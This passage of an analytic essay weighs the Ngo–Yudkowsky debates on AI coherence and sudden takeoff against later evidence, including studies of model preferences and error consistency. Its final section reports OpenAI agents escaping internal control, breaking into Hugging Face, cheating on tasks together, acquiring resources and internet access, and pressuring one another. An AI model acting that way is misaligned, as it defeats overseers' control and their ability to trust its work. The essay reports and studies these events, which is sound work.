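In the last round of this argument, Yudkowsky objected that Ngo was treating probability theory and Newton's theory of gravity as the same kind of thing. Gravity is a claim about the world, and people came to trust it because of successes such as the prediction of Neptune. Yudkowsky considered probability and expected utility more like calculus. He said it would be confused to ask Newton to show that calculus was powerful enough for the planets by using it to produce something valuable, as an alchemist might. The sensible question is how we know that the planets move as the mathematics describes. Likewise, he said, Ngo should ask how we know that AI will come close to the abstraction. Rob Bensinger, Yudkowsky's colleague at MIRI, later reprinted the exchange at the start of a log of a conversation between Shah and Yudkowsky.

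Ngo answered that he first had to ask whether the abstraction made sense, since Yudkowsky had it in his head and he did not. Hearing that consequentialism predicts something was about as informative to Ngo as hearing from the investor George Soros that "reflexivity", Soros's theory of markets, predicts something. Such ideas may not be defined well enough, outside a few special cases, to predict anything reliably. Ngo said a full explanation would be best, but since Yudkowsky found that so hard to give, impressive predictions were a fallback. He compared asking for predictions to asking people to bet, which helps separate real predictions from stories made up afterward.

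Yudkowsky's comparison is a good answer to the complaint that expected utility theory has made no successful prediction like that of Neptune. But it also shows that his case lacks a way to measure utilities. Astronomers know which quantity to call position and how to measure it, so anyone can check whether the planets fit the equations. Nobody in the exchange said how to find the utilities in a brain or a neural network. Wentworth did explain how to find them in bacteria, which suggests that Ngo's demand is not unreasonable. He also granted that he knows of no good mathematical formulation of what Yudkowsky calls consequentialism.

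### From chimpanzees to humans

Near the end of the session, Yudkowsky applied the demand for predictions to Christiano's *Takeoff Speeds*. Much of it explains why its theories need not fit even the known speed of progress in human evolution, and Yudkowsky wondered whether Ngo had held that against it. He suspected that people raise this kind of objection very selectively.

The speed of human evolution matters to Yudkowsky because it bears on how abruptly general ability can appear. He and Soares restated the argument in *Will AI cross critical thresholds and take off?*, part of the online material for their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Human brains are three or four times larger than chimpanzee brains but otherwise much the same. They grew gradually, but a huge gap in ability opened quickly by evolutionary standards. Yudkowsky and Soares think the same can probably happen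 with AI, and that nobody knows how near it is.

To explain how one change could improve so many abilities, Yudkowsky told Ngo that the human brain is large "but the coherence in it is simple", and that simple patterns generalize widely. The rule for adding numbers, for example, is much shorter than a table of sums, and it works for numbers that nobody has added. Ngo and Yudkowsky had discussed a similar point in the first session. People have a visual cortex and no "Car Design Cortex", as Yudkowsky put it, but they can still design cars.

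Ngo gave his alternative in a document dated 25 September, which he and Yudkowsky published with comments. He doubted that the underlying algorithms had changed much, since human and chimpanzee brains are so similar and evolution had so little time to change them. He pointed instead to bigger brains, small adaptations that make infants attend to language and copy others, and the rich culture in which humans grow up. He argued that evolution barely selected chimpanzees for skill with technology, because that skill brings little benefit without a culture that accumulates knowledge.

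Ngo thought culture had stayed so limited because cultural accumulation is very sensitive to how faithfully each generation copies the last. Suppose each generation learns a fraction f of its parents' techniques and invents one more. The number of techniques then settles at 1/(1 − f), which is 2 if f is 0.5, 10 if f is 0.9, and 100 if f is 0.99. So a modest improvement in copying can look like a leap in intelligence. But developers train AI on human language and culture from the start, so Ngo did not expect later systems to get a large gain from this source.

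He drew some predictions from his account, though most are hard to test. One was that chimpanzees with human instincts for cultural learning, raised in a human culture, could do a range of manual jobs. Another was that an AI trained only to answer questions, and as good at it as a person, would have about as much trouble acting in the world as chimpanzees have learning science. The researcher Beth Barnes doubted this because she thought predicting the world and influencing it might have much more in common than science has with surviving among chimpanzees.

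Another commenter, Carl Shulman, pointed out that sudden gains could have sources other than culture. A mind that gets each step of an argument right 99% of the time completes a hundred steps without error about 37% of the time, while one that gets each step right 99.9% of the time does so about 90% of the time. So a small gain in reliability could make a large difference in programming, engineering or strategy.

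In a later conversation, Yudkowsky granted that culture had been a threshold for humans but thought the lesson was to expect other thresholds in AI, which nobody could name yet. He added that people can run more AI but can't enlarge human brains or join them together. Ngo replied that it was difficult at the time to improve a neural network by giving it more computing power after training. Developers have since found ways to do this. Yudkowsky also said that he had a more detailed picture of what AGI needs but would not describe it, because a correct description could help somebody build it. That may be a good reason to withhold the picture, but it means other people can't count it as evidence.

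Ngo's account weakens the argument for a sudden jump more than it weakens the argument for generality. Culture can explain why human achievements took off when they did, but not how a brain that evolved on the savanna can learn rocket engineering. To explain that, Ngo also has to assume that the brain's abilities extend far beyond the tasks it evolved to do. The Apollo program is good evidence that they do, and that people can work toward a distant outcome in a new domain. It is much weaker evidence that such minds come to have one consistent set of goals, since the engineers who built the rockets presumably kept the usual human mixture of ambitions, loyalties and scruples.

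Ngo also expected gradual change because people will fill in whatever AI can't yet do. Early humans had no other intelligent species to learn culture from, so they had no such help to make their progress more gradual. Yudkowsky agreed that something like this would happen, and took it as a reason to expect little economic effect until AI could bypass the human economy altogether. People can make the change more gradual only while AI still needs them for part of the work, so a period of useful but limited AI could last years and still end abruptly.

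## What AI systems since 2021 show about coherence and sudden gains

Ngo got Yudkowsky to make several forecasts on 14 September 2021, and some can now be checked. Yudkowsky reread the log on 14 November and revised how strongly he had stated two of the forecasts.

In the one forecast about how AI will think, Yudkowsky predicted that a large neural network trained until it solves many novel problems will tend to give weights to features of outcomes and to possible courses of events. He expected that, by default, it would usually and roughly multiply these weights to divide limited resources between conflicting plans, putting more effort into plans with higher expected utility. The other forecasts were about what people would see before AGI arrived.

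### Cars, companions and GDP

Ngo asked how governments might behave after a decade that brought a century's worth of change and made people ten times richer. Yudkowsky expected nothing close to that and said, "I expect AGI to kill everyone before self-driving cars are commercialized." In November he called this incautious and suggested replacing "expect" with "would very tentatively guess that" or "would not be the least bit surprised if".

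Events have contradicted the original wording of Yudkowsky's forecast. Waymo sells rides in driverless cars, and the use of driverless taxis in California grew eightfold in one year. But Waymo had already opened a public driverless service in Phoenix in 2020, so Yudkowsky presumably meant cars in much wider use. That version of the forecast remains open, because driverless cars are still nowhere near replacing human drivers on a large scale. He also thought that whoever built AGI could build a self-driving car, and that the hard part would be getting it approved and deployed in time.

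Yudkowsky said he would not be surprised by online anime companions with impressively humanlike conversation, because nobody would need a regulator's permission to release them. He was right, as companion chatbots are now common. Ngo had expected him to name something more advanced, and more advanced products followed. Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien date the rise of AI agents that can automate hours of programming to 2025 in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: One Year Closer* (2026).

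Yudkowsky also expected GDP to stay on its earlier trend until the world ended. He thought laboratories might well demonstrate impressive things, but he mostly ruled out AI staying at some level for ten years while companies perfected it, regulators approved it and everyone adopted it. During the session he said he did not feel confident about this, but in November he wrote that he had understated his confidence. He would be "very pleasantly surprised" by five years in which AI could dramatically raise world GDP and people were using it to do so.

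World output has not risen above its trend by anything like the 10% that Yudkowsky mentioned as an example. That fits his forecast that there would be no large economic boom before AGI, but cannot confirm it, because such a boom could still happen.

Yudkowsky's explanation was that regulation limits the economy more than technology does. He said that builders could already manufacture cheap houses, but the construction industry had lobbied successfully against them, and that scientists could already design a vaccine in a day. He therefore expected AI to raise GDP mainly where it gave people new ways around the rules. He could imagine GDP falling by 5% if language models learned to file lawsuits and environmental objections automatically. This was also one of his reasons for expecting the world to end suddenly, since regulation would not stop nanomachines from eating the biosphere.

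Shah called this a fair point and moved somewhat toward expecting fewer AI products in use before dangerous AI exists. Ngo thought the barriers were a huge problem but not nearly severe enough to cause a fast takeoff, though he admitted he had no strong arguments for this. Carl Shulman offered some in *Shulman and Yudkowsky on AI progress*, another of the MIRI conversations. He pointed to warehouses, farm machinery and food processing, where regulators mostly permit automation. He said Amazon's warehouses were already full of robots and that robotics software was holding them back.

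AI has since spread quickly in conversation and programming. That fits Yudkowsky's explanation, because these activities need few permits, but it fits Shulman's just as well, because they don't require robots.

### The strawberries and the "half-capable" window

Yudkowsky's most specific forecast was that people could not get an AI to build a system that makes two strawberries identical down to the cells, though not the molecules, without the world ending. Even if a safe AI could do it, he thought a world-ending one would do it first. He meant the task to require inventing a whole engineering discipline in a domain where fully detailed simulations take too much computing power to run in large numbers. No AI has done this, so the forecast is untested.

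Soares thought Yudkowsky was fairly confident that there would be no "half-capable" window between shallow pattern-memorizers and AI that steers hard toward outcomes. Yudkowsky was less sure than that, and said he would have no right to "yell at reality" if the window appeared. Ngo hoped people would learn practical alignment early in the window and perhaps use AI to save the world midway through it. As Soares understood him, Ngo also expected a couple of warning shots before the decisive period.

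In a later conversation with Ngo, Yudkowsky granted that GPT-3 was some evidence for a view close to Christiano's. The evidence is much stronger now. In September 2026, OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* that it had built an automated "research intern", a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still set the priorities and judged which results to pursue. Ngo expected roughly this kind of AI, very useful and still dependent on people.

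OpenAI's second *Research acceleration* report, from November, estimates that in October the company's agents completed 46% of the delegated tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March, without human intervention. For tasks of four to eight hours, the figure rose from 13% to 35%, so the success rate on the longer tasks went from a little over half the rate on the shorter ones to about three quarters. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) cautions that the mix of tasks changed, so researchers may have become better at choosing what to delegate.

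The rates also varied by type of work. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026), OpenAI estimated success at 79% for monitoring training runs and 25% for writing the code that serves models to users. This unevenness favors Ngo's picture, in which people do the work AI can't yet do. But it's weak evidence against Yudkowsky's, because human professionals are also better at some tasks than others, and a general ability could improve all the rates while leaving large differences between them.

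Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* finds a clear speedup in several measures of ability, which seems to have begun with the reasoning models of 2024. These are language models trained to work through a problem at length before answering. Epoch AI warns that the speedup may be smaller where correct answers are hard to verify, since its measures lean toward programming and mathematics. OpenAI's mathematical results of October 2026 are also from a field where a computer can check a formal proof, so they are weak evidence about the strawberry task, which would require the AI to learn from slow experiments.

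Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, found that almost everyone, including AI researchers and forecasters with excellent records, had underestimated AI progress over the previous 18 months. These errors do not prove a sudden jump, because a smooth curve that was steeper than expected would have produced them too.

Hacking may be the closest thing to a sudden jump in ability. Yudkowsky and colleagues write that by March 2026 Anthropic had "stumbled upon" nation-state-level hacking ability in its model Mythos. If so, Anthropic did not foresee an important ability. It did have time to respond, and in April it announced a project to head off a cybersecurity crisis.

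Some people who worked at MIRI understood Yudkowsky to expect AI to go from almost useless for intellectual work to overpowering humanity within days, weeks or months. Others deny that he claimed this. If he did, his prediction was wrong, judging by the last few years. His forecast about five years remains untested, because even if the five years began with the agents of 2025, they would end in 2030.

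The Rundown AI reports an estimate by METR, an independent evaluator, that Anthropic's models were improving on well-defined tasks at 1.9 times their historical rate, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR thought AI assistance probably explained most of the increase, though it had no controlled experiment. If that is right, the half-capable AI that Ngo placed his hopes in is already shortening the time people have to learn from it.

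### Do larger models have more consistent preferences?

In *Utility Engineering* (2025), Mazeika, Yin and colleagues tested whether language models rank outcomes consistently. They wrote 500 descriptions of possible outcomes, such as "You receive a pet parrot", and had 23 models choose between pairs of them, answering only A or B. They asked about each pair repeatedly, and in both orders because a model might favor the first option.

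They then looked for circular preferences, which make a money pump possible. If a model decided every pair by tossing a coin, its preferences would be circular in a quarter of all sets of three outcomes. For the largest models, the rate was below 1%.

Mazeika and colleagues also fitted utilities to the answers. Because a model may answer differently on different occasions, they gave each outcome x an average utility μ(x) and a variance σ²(x). The probability of choosing x over y is then

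P(x over y) = Φ( (μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y)) ),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If the averages are 1 apart and each variance is 0.5, the model should choose the better outcome Φ(1) = 84% of the time. This formula fitted larger models better. Their utilities for gambles, such as an even chance of $100 or nothing, also came closer to the average utility of the possible outcomes, as expected utility theory requires.

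The researchers could also predict the fitted utilities from the models' internal activity, and in large models these predictions explained the choices almost as well as the fitted utilities did. Nobody in the 2021 exchange had said how to find utilities inside a neural network, and this result is a first step. But researchers can sometimes read information out of a network even when that information plays little part in the network's choices.

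The test requires an answer of A or B even from a respondent who has no preference between Rome and Paris. Mazeika and colleagues take growing decisiveness as a sign of completeness, the most disputed part of the theory. But their method can't distinguish valuing two things equally from having no preference between them, and Thornley's argument depends on that difference.

One of their results is also evidence against expected utility. They asked models to choose between $1,000 now and other sums later, and found that larger models' choices fit hyperbolic discounting more closely, as human choices do. A hyperbolic discounter might value a sum due in t months at 1/(1 + t) of its face value. It prefers $1,000 now to $1,500 in a month, which is worth only $750 to it. If both payments are a year further away, they are worth about $77 and $107, so it prefers the $1,500. Its preference will reverse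 as the payments get closer, so somebody could charge it a small fee to switch to the later payment and another to switch back. The same models that almost never have circular preferences among outcomes may therefore be open to a money pump spread over time.

Stated choices are also weak evidence about actions, because the model gives up nothing by answering. A model could learn from human writing how people usually rank outcomes and reproduce that ranking without trying to bring any of them about. The utilities of larger models grew more alike, and Mazeika and colleagues suspect that overlapping training data is the reason, which fits this explanation. Besides having models choose between A and B, the researchers asked open questions, such as which painting to save from a museum fire. The largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60% of the time. The ranking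 therefore helps predict another kind of answer, but this doesn't show that it predicts actions. Yudkowsky's forecast was about dividing limited resources, so a direct test would give an agent a budget and several conflicting jobs, then check whether its stated ranking predicts how it divides the budget.

### Do their errors become more erratic?

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, asked whether AI fails by consistently pursuing the wrong thing or by behaving erratically. They gave models the same task at least 30 times and split the error into two parts:

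error = bias² + variance.

Bias measures how far the model's typical answer is from the right one, and variance measures how much its answers differ from each other. A model that always picks the same wrong option has only bias. "Error-incoherence" is the share of the error that comes from variance. It differs from coherence in the theorems, which concerns preferences.

On science questions, programming tasks and questions about AI safety, this share rose as models reasoned longer or took more actions. Models think longer about hard problems, so difficulty could have explained the rise. To test this, the researchers compared the longer half of repeated attempts at the same task with the shorter half. The longer attempts scored about as well, but their errors were less consistent.

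As models in the Qwen3 family grew, their errors became more systematic on easy questions but tended to become more erratic on the hardest ones, though the latter trend was noisy. Hägele and colleagues conclude that future AI failures may look more like industrial accidents than like the steady pursuit of a wrong goal.

However, the share of error due to variance can rise as a model becomes more reliable. In the paper's programming tests, a model that passes a given check with probability p has an average error of 1 − p and a variance of p(1 − p), so the share, or error-incoherence, is p. If a model improves from passing half the time to passing 90% of the time, its error falls from 0.5 to 0.1, but its error-incoherence on that check rises from 50% to 90% because most of the remaining error is chance. This does not explain the result about longer attempts, which scored about the same as shorter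 ones.

Varied failures can also come from a steady aim, just as a chess player who always wants to win will lose in many different ways. The experiment does count against a steady *wrong* aim on these tasks, which would show up as bias. For example, Anthropic's Sonnet 4 gave a different response almost every time to a question about being disconnected, which is hard to reconcile with one fixed attitude to shutdown. But most of the other tasks gave the models little reason to aim for anything except the right answer.

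### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. According to Yudkowsky and colleagues, agents had started breaking loose inside OpenAI in May and soon reached the internet, and OpenAI gave only a partial account at the end of July. By the time METR published an investigation in August, it was clear that the situation was much worse than the first announcements had implied.

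In a review of the year marking the first anniversary of the book by Yudkowsky and Soares, Yudkowsky and colleagues give a prominent place to swarms of AI agents. They write that these agents coordinated to cheat on tasks, acquired resources and internet access, chose leaders, debated and pressured one another, and sometimes sacrificed themselves.

The case for reading this as outcome-seeking is strong. The agents wanted a result, met a barrier and found a way around it that their makers did not intend. Yudkowsky said in 2021 that people do this when a regulation blocks one way of making money, and that AI would do it too. The evidence is also what the agents did, so the objection that a system may not act on its survey answers does not apply. And if the agents did sacrifice themselves, at least some of them were acting for something beyond their own survival.

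It is much weaker evidence of a stable utility function. If the agents debated and pressured one another, what each of them did probably depended partly on what its neighbors told it. An agent that cheats to pass a task may also want nothing in particular once the task is over, and we would expect training that rewards good scores to produce agents that want good scores. Yudkowsky can reply that his argument never needed the goal to be permanent for the behavior to be dangerous, and he would be right about the break-in. But an AI that steers the whole future toward one outcome has to keep wanting that outcome from one task to the next, and cheating on tasks does not show that these agents kept a goal in this way.

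The incident also supports Ngo's view, since he expected this sort of warning shot and Yudkowsky did not. It doesn't settle whether people will learn enough from it.

Yudkowsky's forecast about large networks has partly come true. They solve many novel problems, and as agents they sometimes work around obstacles to reach an outcome. His prediction that they would multiply weights to divide resources is supported only by models' stated preferences and has not been tested in agents' behavior.
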